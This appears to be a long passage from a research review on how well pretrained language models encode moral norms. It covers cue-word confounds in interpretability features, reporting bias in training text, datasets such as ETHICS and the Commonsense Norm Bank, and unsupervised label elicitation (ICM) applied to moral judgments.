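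### When a "moral" feature detects the word "morally"

The cue-word explanation fails for the attention heads but fits sparse autoencoder features rather well. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned collection. Researchers often name a feature after the prompts that activate it. Liga and colleagues found features that separated moral from neutral prompts, and a researcher might reasonably have called these moral features.

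Exchanging the endings of the prompts showed, however, that these features responded mainly to the final word. In one model, their average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. It rose to 0.096 when the neutral prompts ended in "morally" and fell to 0.007 when the moral prompts ended in "typically". The new pairs gave a similar result for all 14 collections of features. When both kinds of phrase ended in "morally", descriptive phrases (such as one about a harvest after steady rain) activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases (such as one about comforting a child).

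The models may still encode moral content beyond the word. The features captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so that content may lie in the part of the hidden state that they miss. The result mainly matters for study design, because a study in which every moral prompt contains a moral word and no neutral prompt does can find a "moral" feature that only detects the word.

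### Moral value in ratings of grammar and price

If models use a general sense of good and bad, one kind of value might distort their ratings of another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this with 17 actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral. They wrote each action in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and asked people and models to rate the sentences separately for morality and grammar.

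Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but ratings from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave an average grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects. A correlation of 0.40 remained after the sentences were matched for how predictable they were to the model, so the unusualness of immoral or ungrammatical sentences probably does not explain the effect.

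The distortion was larger for ratings of economic value. Another set of sentences described actions with an unrelated watch or clock in the background. The model's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with moral ratings, but only at 0.24 with the objects' real prices.

The distortion was not equal in both directions. The same model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with human moral ratings and at only 0.05 with grammar. If a single signal of good and bad had produced every rating, spelling mistakes should have lowered the moral rating of a good deed. The results support an overlap between kinds of value, but not the extreme view that a model has only one kind of value. They are also weak evidence about base models, because most of the open models in the study were instruction-tuned, and tuning may have caused some of the overlap.

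### What distinguishes moral pairs from other norms

The study by Liga and colleagues also contains evidence against the extreme view. The researchers ended the prompt with "is a matter of" and gave five example sentences to supply the five possible labels, such as morality, safety and manners. Every model ranked the annotators' label as most probable for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. The models must therefore encode which kind of norm a phrase involves, even though the ten heads contribute equally to verdicts of every kind.

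This information slightly influences moral verdicts. For the eight models with up to 3 billion weights, the researchers estimated which direction in the hidden states makes moral words more probable. When they removed this direction or replaced it with the direction for another standard, seven of the models showed a 2 to 11% weaker preference for the better version in moral pairs. Preferences on other pairs fell by less or not at all. Removing the ten heads had weakened the preference by about a fifth to a quarter, so moral verdicts seem to depend much more on general evaluation than on anything specific to morality.

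The most informative controls are probably 23 sets of "twins", whose members differ only in who bears the consequences. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while driving off without fastening your own is mainly imprudent. Both acts are bad and the wording is nearly identical, so a classifier could not easily tell them apart by tone or general badness. A classifier trained on the hidden states for the main pairs still picked out the moral member in 90% of the twins. The models' verdicts differed less reliably between twins. Testing the 14 models with and without "morally" in the prompt gave 28 comparisons. The models favored the better version more strongly for the moral twin in 11 of these and less strongly in none.

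In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson finds that the probe directions for six kinds of moral concern are distinct but share a component, with an average cosine of 0.26. Directions for six unrelated properties, including tense, topic and sentiment, averaged only 0.013, so the shared component is not just a by-product of how the probes were built. But moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he has not compared them with sentences that are emotional without being moral.

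A model could absorb moral norms even if it used the same mechanism for moral and other evaluations. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment. Elliot Turiel treats morality as a domain of its own, while Jonathan Haidt treats moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity for evaluation. If a model ranks comforting a child above mocking one because people rank them that way, it has learned a moral norm in the descriptive sense, even if the same attention heads help it rank a polite guest above a rude one.

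### Moral differences that depend on context

Many of the pairs about norms replace a pleasant word with an unpleasant one, such as "comforting" with "mocking", so they are a better test of general evaluation than of word tone. Reblitz-Richardson addressed word tone with a second set of 200 pairs, which he calls compositional because their moral difference depends on how the words combine. One pair contrasts lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother with lying to them to humiliate him. Both use the same verb, and the words that change are milder than "betrayed". He excluded 47 strongly loaded words, including "murder" and "stole".

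The pairs follow four constructions, with 50 pairs each. One changes the motive for an act, as in the example about lying. The others change its target (giving bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger), its consequence (keeping a secret so that a sister stays safe or is hurt) or the role of someone involved (freeing an innocent or a guilty prisoner). A bag-of-words classifier reached only 0.63 on these pairs, so individual words are much less predictive here than in the set with "betrayed" and "greeted".

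In the main test, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of the words that distinguish the two versions. A bag-of-words classifier can learn that "protect" goes with the better version, but that doesn't help it choose between "hungry" and "wealthy", and its accuracy fell to 0.598. The probe on the hidden states of OLMo-2 1B reached 0.848, nearly the same as its 0.858 on new pairs from familiar constructions. It reached 0.81 on the pairs about roles, where individual words helped least, without training on that construction.

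This rules out memorization of particular words by the probe, which was a serious possibility for the simpler pairs. It also shows that a model has the relevant information without instruction tuning or preference training. This ability appears a little later in pretraining than the detection of loaded words, perhaps because it requires the model to combine information from several words.

However, the test does not fully rule out tone. "Protect" and "safe" are both more pleasant than "humiliate" and "hurt", and a language model can represent that similarity between different words. A probe that relied on tone could therefore transfer between constructions where a bag-of-words classifier fails. Reblitz-Richardson compared the probe only with word counts. Repeating the transfer test with averaged fixed word vectors, or with human ratings of how pleasant each word is, would show how much tone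 contributes.

In some of his pairs, the better act is described with the less pleasant word. Giving bread to the hungry stranger is better than giving it to the wealthy one, but "hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy", so a probe that relied on tone alone would tend to get this pair wrong. Accuracy was at least 0.80 whichever construction he held out, including the one about targets. If many pairs in that construction resemble the bread pair, tone alone is unlikely to explain the result.

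General evaluation could still explain the results of the whole test. The dataset labels giving bread to a wealthy stranger as immoral, though most people would probably call it pointless or misdirected. Protecting a brother is better than humiliating him by several standards, including kindness, family feeling and the brother's own interests. A probe could separate all of these pairs by detecting which version describes the better state of affairs, without any information about whether the difference is moral.

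## Reporting bias and moral common sense that goes unstated

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen, or how widely people believe them, and how often people write them down. Writers dwell on the unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted. They report wrongdoing more than ordinary decency, and they rarely write that one should not hit a stranger. Even a perfect measurement of what a model absorbed from text would therefore capture only norms as people write about them. On the third view of what models absorb, reporting bias limits how well a model trained on text can reflect the norms people actually hold.

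### Why people leave out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, described the problem when many researchers were collecting general knowledge by counting how often texts supported a claim. They compared such counts with reality, using about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. People in the text "were late" about 15 times as often as they "were on time". In the United States that year, motorcycles crashed about 1,200 times as often as planes, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

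Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the distortion. One comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation follow cooperative rules, including a maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two, because listeners already assume two. The other reason is that people write about what interests or matters to them, even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire will mention the people who died but probably not the deer.

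These two reasons lead to different predictions about morality. The norm against hitting strangers is obvious, so Grice's maxim predicts that few people will state it. But people care a great deal about violations, so they should write about those often.

Unstated beliefs can also leave indirect traces in text. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker expected it to break. Gordon and Van Durme recommended looking for such constructions. Moral norms can leave similar traces. "He didn't even apologize" makes little sense unless the reader thinks he owed someone an apology, and "Sorry I'm late" implies a norm of punctuality.

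### Tests on models from 2018 to 2023

A simple formula shows what a model would learn if it only reproduced the frequencies in its text. Let f be how often an act happens and r the chance that someone writes about it when it does. Then:

share of mentions for act i = fᵢ × rᵢ / sum over all acts j of (fⱼ × rⱼ)

The shares match the real frequencies only if r is the same for every act. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly argues that a model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" on a coin flip may reflect which result people bother to report, unless the prompt makes clear that someone always reports the outcome. But a language model does more than count, and it might correct for the bias by combining indirect evidence from many contexts.

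Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on 20 things that people do or that happen to them. They estimated real frequencies from mostly American statistics and took text frequencies from a large collection of web phrases. For the models, they used the probabilities assigned to words that complete sentences such as "The person is …". The table gives each event's approximate share of the 20-event total.

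| Event | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Being arrested | 5.1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| Being abused | 0.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Being murdered | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% |

In reality, breathing makes up about 24% of the total, while murder, abuse and arrests each make up less than a billionth. BERT partly corrected the text's bias by giving breathing a larger share and arrests a smaller one, but both models exaggerated murder and abuse even more than the text did. Over all 20 events, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were each further from the real frequencies than the text was. With one method of choosing words, both the small and large versions of GPT-2 continued a sentence about a man who received a parking ticket by having him arrested.

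Shwartz and Choi concede that a model's scores are not estimates of frequency. People who write "The person is" rarely continue with "breathing", so a model that predicts text well should not do so either. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what these models wrote by default, but weaker evidence of what they had learned.

Colors make a cleaner test, because researchers can ask people directly what color an object usually is. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected such ratings for 521 common objects. "Green banana" appears several times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books, although most people think of bananas as yellow. The models' color predictions followed the text more closely than they followed the human ratings. For objects with one typical color, choosing the color that appeared most often with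 the object in books was right 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the best version of RoBERTa.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with larger models and got a different result. For the same one-color objects, the largest GPT-3 model reached 82.3% and Google's PaLM 80.8% when the prompt included five worked examples. As GPT-3 grew from roughly 350 million to 175 billion weights, the correlation between its predictions and human ratings on the full set of objects rose from 0.25 to 0.62. Their correlation with the counts from books rose at first and then leveled off at about 0.56, so larger models had improved at more than copying word pairs.

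Without the worked examples, PaLM was right only 53.0% of the time. Its weights were the same with and without them, so the bias in its answers came partly from how the researchers asked. Liu and colleagues also warn that the larger models may have memorized longer passages that do mention typical colors, which the counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss.

Results for events were less encouraging than those for colors. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five base models on pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. When one sentence described an impossible event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models gave the possible event a higher probability in 93 to 98% of pairs. When the less plausible event was merely unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The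 boy tutored the nanny", they gave the more likely event a higher probability in 74 to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for average human ratings. Larger models did better, but even one with 30 billion weights did not match people.

Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias could explain the gap, since unlikely events appear in text more often than they happen, while impossible ones almost never appear. They also suggest that a model may be less certain who did what to whom when both participants are people. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

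These results come from models that are several years old, and the failures of BERT and GPT-2 are weak evidence about current models. But the results show that a bias that seemed in 2020 and 2021 to be built into learning from text had greatly diminished in at least one domain by 2022.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests show that increasing model size does not reliably fix the problem. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 35 base models, including some from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, could distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones. In the hardest pairs, the impossible sentence contained a word related to the topic and the possible sentence did not. For example, a car got a parking ticket from "the explorer" in the possible sentence and from "the brake" in the impossible one. No model did better than chance on these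 pairs, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

The related word misled the models here, so this is not a pure case of reporting bias. But the result is a reason not to treat a sentence's probability as a measure of what a model has learned about the world. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used hidden states instead. They computed a direction from pairs of sentences that differed in how possible the event was, then used it to sort pairs from other datasets, including the English sentences from Michaelov and colleagues. In models with at least 2 billion weights, this worked at least as well as sentence probabilities, even for the pairs with misleading words. The models contained much of the information about what can happen, although their word predictions did not reliably reflect it.

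The strongest recent evidence that scale can fail to make up for what people leave unsaid comes from models trained on images and captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in a collection of about two billion really describe where objects are in relation to each other. People write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat to the left of a dog". Across 32 models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of this data, neither more data nor more weights helped with spatial relations or with telling "before" from "after". Both helped only slightly with negation and more with counting, which captions mention more often.

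The contrast with colors probably depends on whether other text reveals what people leave out. A model can infer that bananas are yellow from texts about ripeness, paint and fruit bowls, even if few of them contain the phrase "yellow banana". But if a caption doesn't mention that the cat was on the left, nothing else in it reveals the cat's position. Moral norms seem closer to colors, because an unstated norm can still affect how people describe those who break it. This is only an analogy, since none of these experiments measured approval or disapproval.

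### Frequency and approval

Reporting bias can distort both how common an act appears and how people appear to judge it, but the first distortion need not cause the second. Suppose a city's residents help strangers 200,000 times in a year and hit them 1,000 times, but are far more likely to write about the hitting. Their writing could exaggerate how common hitting is and still accurately reflect how they judge it.

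| | Helping a stranger | Hitting a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Times it happens | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that someone writes about it | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 10 |
| Mentions | 200 | 400 |
| Mentions with words of praise | 90 | 8 |
| Mentions with words of blame | 4 | 240 |
| (Praise − blame) / mentions | +0.43 | −0.58 |

Someone who went by the number of mentions would think that hitting strangers was twice as common as helping them, when helping is actually 200 times more common. But the words around the mentions show that people approve of helping and condemn hitting. If residents wrote about hitting twice as often, but with the same proportions of praise and blame, the last row would stay the same.

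Log-probability scores have the same advantage. The prompt already names the act, so how often people mention it largely cancels out. Over-reporting of murder should therefore make a model overestimate how often people kill, without making it rank killing as acceptable.

A model may still confuse how often something happens with whether people approve of it when a prompt leaves room for both. BERT's choice of "common" and "normal" for harming strangers may be an example, because both words can describe frequency rather than approval. That would fit a bias towards reporting violence, although a single prompt cannot establish this.

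Text can also misstate approval itself, if people who condemn an act are more likely to write about it than people who accept it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 people think eating meat is fine and 20 think it is wrong. People who see nothing wrong with it have little reason to say so, and only 1 in 40 of them writes about the morality of eating meat. Half of those who object do. The text then contains 2 approving writers and 10 condemning ones. In general:

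approving writers / condemning writers = (people who approve / people who condemn) × (chance that an approver writes / chance that a condemner writes)

Here the ratio is (80/20) × (0.025/0.5) = 0.2, so a four-to-one majority in favor becomes a five-to-one majority against.

The Darmstadt group's moral direction gave eating meat a much lower score than people did. This may be because people rarely write that they approve of eating meat, or because meat is associated with killing. The group did not count approving and condemning passages in the training text, so its study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

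The formula also shows that reporting bias most easily reverses norms on which people are closely divided. If 99 of 100 people condemn hitting strangers, the one who approves would have to be more than 99 times as likely to write about it as each of the others before approval outnumbered condemnation. If people split 55 to 45 on an act, the minority would only have to be slightly more than 1.2 times as likely to write about it. Reporting bias is therefore a much better objection to claims about divorce or gambling than to claims about murder.

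The direct evidence for a moral reporting bias is thin. Shwartz and Choi included murder, abuse and arrest among their events, but they measured how common the models made these events seem, not whether the models condemned them. A good moral test would need human judgments, text counts and model predictions for the same items, as the color studies had. Researchers could then see whether a model's predictions match the human judgments or the text counts when the two disagree. They would have to count praise and blame in the model's own training text and include acts that people accept but seldom defend in writing.

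### Writing the unstated norms down

Some researchers studying everyday knowledge responded to reporting bias by paying people to write down what texts leave out. Social Chemistry 101 (2020), by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, did the same for norms. The team gathered about 104,000 short descriptions of situations from Reddit forums where people confess or ask whether they behaved badly, from the advice column Dear Abby and from a collection of short stories. Crowd workers, nearly all living in the United States, then wrote the rules of thumb they thought applied. For someone running a blender at five in the morning, a worker might write that it is rude to make loud noises early in the morning. The workers produced about 292,000 rules and labeled them by features such as how many people would probably agree.

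Moral Stories (2021), by Denis Emelin and colleagues, turned some of these rules into 12,000 short narratives. Workers took a norm and wrote a situation, a person's intention, an action that respects the norm, an action that breaks it, and the consequences of each action. The Commonsense Norm Bank (2021), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, combined judgments from both collections and several others, including ETHICS, into about 1.7 million examples. The researchers used it to train Delphi, a model that judges acts users describe.

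The need for these collections suggests that explicit statements of everyday norms are hard to find in ordinary text, but a model trained on that text may still have learned the norms. Researchers need explicit judgments to train and test a model that gives moral verdicts, whatever the model learned in pretraining. PaLM already had much of the information about colors that its first answers did not show, and the same could be true of moral norms.

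Kamath and colleagues found that people leave out a lot of information because nobody asks for it. They gave annotators the same 100 images with different instructions. When asked only for a caption, annotators included a negation in two of the 100 captions and described what came before or after in two. When the instructions explicitly asked for such information, those counts rose to 52 and 44. Asking for longer captions did not have this effect. The annotators could easily supply the missing facts, just as crowd workers can explain why running a blender at dawn is rude.

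Asking people for norms still leaves some bias. The workers wrote new rules, but most of the situations came from confessions, advice columns and online disputes, which people had written because something had gone wrong or seemed doubtful. The collections therefore state many norms behind conflicts, but probably still under-represent norms that people follow so consistently that no conflict arises. The rules also reflect the judgments of a fairly small group of American crowd workers, so a model's agreement with them is weaker evidence of how people elsewhere would judge the same situations.

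## How well base models judge right and wrong when asked

The researchers who built the Commonsense Norm Bank called it a moral textbook for machines because they thought language models learn too little about right and wrong from ordinary text. Results with early models seemed to support this view. More recent experiments suggest that a base model can label many everyday acts correctly without any human examples, even if it does badly when asked directly.

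### Early results with GPT-3

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that several of the studies above used. In its commonsense task, a model judges whether the narrator of a scenario did something clearly wrong. In the justice and deontology tasks, it judges whether a claim or an excuse is reasonable; in the virtue task, whether a character trait fits someone's conduct; and in the utilitarianism task, which of two experiences is more pleasant.

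GPT-3, then a new base model, averaged 39.3% over the benchmark's five tasks with a few labeled examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The best of several small models fine-tuned on the benchmark's training examples averaged 71.0%.

That average understates how well GPT-3 did, because in three of the tasks a model only scored if it got every item in a group of related items right. Justice items come in groups of four, so guessing succeeds 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 6%. GPT-3 succeeded 15.2% of the time, which corresponds to getting about 62% of single items right if its errors were independent (0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15). On the commonsense task, where every item counts separately, it scored 73.3%, compared with 50% for guessing and 90.4% for the best fine-tuned model. On a harder version of that task, which the researchers had filtered to remove superficial cues, GPT-3 scored 66.0%, higher than all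 the fine-tuned models.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, they concluded that language models have "limited inherent moral sense" and that developers need to teach them morality explicitly. Their own model, Delphi, which first appeared in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), was right on 92.8% of a sample from the Norm Bank after training on the rest of it. GPT-3 was right on 60.2% without examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already tuned as assistants, reached about 79%.

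Their own results also support a different conclusion, that the models had already learned many of these norms before they were given labeled examples. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the prompt included some labeled examples. A prompt is too short to teach a model the norms of everyday life, so the examples probably helped mainly by making clear what kind of answer was wanted. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training examples, fewer than 2,000, but its developers had built it on a model they had already trained to answer commonsense questions.

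### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Labeled examples show a model what the task is, but they also bring in human moral judgments, so they can't settle how much the model had already learned. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that replaces the human labels with ones the base model produces itself. They call it Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the base model, and it gives each set D a score:

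U(D) = α × sum over i of log P(label i | claim i, all the other labeled claims) − number of contradictions

The first part measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model has already learned. The second part counts pairs of labels that cannot both be right, and it counts each pair twice because the sum runs over both orders. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts.

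Consider four claims:

1. It's kind to comfort a crying child.
2. It's cruel to comfort a crying child.
3. It's wrong to steal from a friend.
4. It's fine to steal from a friend.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and claims 3 and 4 cannot both be true. The table scores four of the possible labelings using invented probabilities and α = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, every label in a row has the same probability given the other three.

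| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The first labeling scores highest. Labeling everything true is even easier to predict, since a model will predict "true" again after three "true" labels, but it scores lower because of the contradictions.

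With a few thousand claims there are far too many labelings to score them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the base model finds more probable, given all the current labels. It can also return to a claim that already has a label, which allows it to correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent options for the two claims and keeps the option with the highest score.
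4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T goes down as the search continues.

The fourth step stops the search from getting stuck with a poor set of labels early on. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and about a 21% chance after 1,000 steps.

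The third step matters more than it appears from the formula. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, so contradictions count for little in the score. In the toy example, calling everything true would then score −14.3, higher than the sensible labeling's −21.1. They report that maximizing the score alone leaves many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly.

When the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the resulting labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model then scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% after fine-tuning on the correct answers. Wen and colleagues write that these results at first seemed too good to be true, so they copied the data into a file without labels and ran the method again. A coauthor also replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

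### Results on moral judgments

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to morality. The study used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. The data were 2,024 true-or-false claims from the Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and 1,024 items from each ETHICS task except virtue.

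When asked without examples, the small Llama model did barely better than chance on the Norm Bank claims, and the large one got about 75% right. With ICM, all four models reached at least 81%. This was better than the tuned chat versions of the same models, whether or not the researchers gave the chat versions human-labeled examples in the prompt. The results on ETHICS varied more:

| Task | Base model | Asked without examples | With ICM |
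|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | below 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

These percentages are not comparable with GPT-3's 15.2% on justice, because Alizadeh and colleagues score each item separately. If all four items in a group had to be right, as in the GPT-3 test, 80% on single items would become about 41%, again assuming independent errors. That is still much higher than GPT-3's score.

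The utilitarianism task involves little weighing of consequences for several people, although Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difficulty of doing this. A model can get some items wrong without making a moral mistake, such as one that asks whether it is more pleasant to play hide-and-seek with a brother who giggles or with one who then naps without whining.

The study also fine-tuned models on their own ICM labels. On the Norm Bank, three of the four did slightly better than with human labels. On ETHICS, fine-tuning on human labels did better than the raw ICM labels, but fine-tuning on the ICM labels closed the gap for most tasks. The study describes its human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model, while the models with ICM labels started from base weights, so a difference between them could come from the starting point as well as from the labels.

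The study also lacks a test of base models with human-labeled examples in the prompt. ICM does better than asking the question without examples, partly because it gives the model a long list of labeled claims in the right format. GPT-3 gained 22.6 percentage points from labeled examples alone, so format may also account for much of ICM's improvement. That would fit the claim that the model already had the moral knowledge, but it would make ICM less important.

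### What coherent labels track

ICM adds no human verdicts, so when its labels agree with human ones, the agreement has to come from what the base model learned in training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a starting assumption about how labels relate to questions, and proves that methods like ICM work when that assumption is close to the process that produced the labels. For moral questions, this means that ICM can recover the annotators' verdicts only if the model already learned something close to their standards in training.

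However, the method can't guarantee that those standards are moral ones. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) studied earlier methods that look for knowledge in a model's hidden states without using labels. It proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency conditions of a leading method, and showed in experiments that such methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent. ICM also requires that labels predict each other, which rules out many arbitrary labelings but still favors whatever distinction the model can predict most easily.

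Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems. They labeled the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one in each pair, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has no bearing on how the model judges poems. The same would presumably happen with a moral code that is rare in the training text.

Word tone is an obvious alternative explanation for a model's accuracy on moral claims. The makers of the Norm Bank produced many of its false claims by using rules to reverse the judgment in true ones, turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". A model could label both correctly by checking whether the tone of "kind" or "rude" matches the tone of the act. High accuracy on these claims is therefore weak evidence that a model can do more than tell what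 sounds good from what sounds bad.

ETHICS provides better evidence against the word-tone explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on averaged word vectors, which discard word order, and it scored only 62.9% on the commonsense task and 44.0% on the filtered version. The justice items are also hard to solve by tone. In one, someone claims to deserve a new car for cleaning their boss's house every day, which is unreasonable but doesn't sound unpleasant. If ICM had mainly found a distinction between pleasant and unpleasant, it should have done well at choosing the more pleasant experience, but that was its worst task. This last argument is only suggestive, because the pairs in that task are often close.

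The search must also determine which group of acts gets the label "true" and which gets "false". Contrast-consistent search, the earlier method that Farquhar and colleagues examined, leaves this open, so researchers usually try both directions and report the better one, which requires human labels. In ICM, the wording of the claims largely decides it. The reversed labeling in the toy example is just as consistent as the winning one, but a model that has learned how people use "true", "kind" and "wrong" will assign it a lower probability. Wen and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA by starting the search with only wrong labels, and accuracy fell only moderately. Alizadeh and colleagues did not report a similar test for moral claims. A person still writes the question, and "What I did was clearly wrong" specifies which standard to apply, though not which acts violate it.

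ICM's mistakes are probably not random. Wen and colleagues compared its labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted until both sets were equally accurate. Models did better with the ICM labels, perhaps because these agree more with the model's own understanding of the task. For morality, this is also a drawback. If the pretraining text overstates disapproval of eating meat, for instance, ICM would produce a coherent set of labels with the same bias, and fine-tuning on them would reinforce it.

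The results also provide little evidence about how models judge contested questions. Hendrycks and colleagues left out divisive topics such as capital punishment and removed scenarios on which annotators disagreed. ICM has to label every claim true or false, so it cannot indicate that people disagree. In a separate test with about 1,000 contentious Reddit posts, even the best of the fine-tuned models from 2020 was only moderately good at distinguishing these from clear cases. Given one of each, it was less certain about the contentious post 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

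### The test of social bias

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm human rights equally for everyone. The test, from the Delphi project, combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, giving 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Any answer that denies a group a right counts as a failure. The base models failed on 11.97% of the sentences on average, their chat versions on 9.85%, and ICM on 4.1%. ICM reduced failures most for groups defined by appearance, race, origin or economic status, and least for those defined by religion, sexual orientation or gender identity.

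This test is the weakest part of the evidence that base models contain good moral judgment. The correct answer to each statement is the same for all 213 groups. ICM rewards labels that are easy to predict from other labels, and the easiest way to do that with 213 nearly identical sentences is to label them all the same. Wen and colleagues had to guard against this because it ruins the results on other tasks, but here it produces a nearly perfect score. ICM might therefore reduce failures on this test without using any moral knowledge about the groups.

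The sentences are also ambiguous. "People from North Korea have the right to equal pay" can be a moral claim or a statement about North Korean law, and a model that labels it false may be correct about the law. When the researchers added the word "should", failures fell substantially for every model. Jiang and colleagues had found the same effect in Delphi, whose failure rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. The test therefore probably counts some descriptions of the world as prejudice.

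### Benchmark items in the training text

A model may also do well on a benchmark because its training text contained the answers. ETHICS has been public since 2020 and the Norm Bank since soon after, and all four models in the moral study are newer than both. Some answers were online even earlier, because about half of the commonsense scenarios are long posts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The training text may therefore have included the verdicts along with the stories.

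Mistral, a small model without human labels, matched the official labels on 96% of the commonsense task. Those labels came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked annotators in India to label the test items, the annotators agreed with the official labels 93.9% of the time. Mistral may have learned British and North American norms very well from English text, or it may have already seen some of the test items.

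Alizadeh and colleagues do not discuss whether the models had memorized the benchmark answers. Wen and colleagues discuss this problem for their own benchmarks, and some of their arguments also apply here. They point out that base models do little better than chance when asked directly, which would be odd if they had memorized the answers. Similarly, the small Llama and Mistral models scored only 65% and 67% on the commonsense task without examples. These low scores do not rule out memorization, because a long list of labeled items in the benchmark's style could help a model recall others from the same source. Wen and colleagues also obtained good results with private data that could not have been in the training text, although those data concerned how helpful, honest and harmless an assistant's answers were, which is only partly a moral question.

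New items would be a better test. Liga and colleagues, for example, wrote phrase pairs for their study of attention heads, and base models tended to evaluate the better version more favorably. However, those pairs are short and easy. A direct test would be to run ICM on scenarios as detailed as those in ETHICS but written after the model's training ended.

### Chatbot text and instruction data in base models

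Even if a model has never encountered the benchmark, its moral knowledge may come from chatbot output rather than ordinary human writing. All four models in the moral study appeared after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Since then, people have posted large amounts of chatbot text online, including moral advice from models that companies had trained to give acceptable answers. A base model that learns from this text picks up some of the results of other models' preference training.

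Developers also add instruction data to pretraining on purpose, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. Alizadeh and colleagues specify that their base models had no instruction tuning or preference training, but the pretraining data could still have included instruction data.

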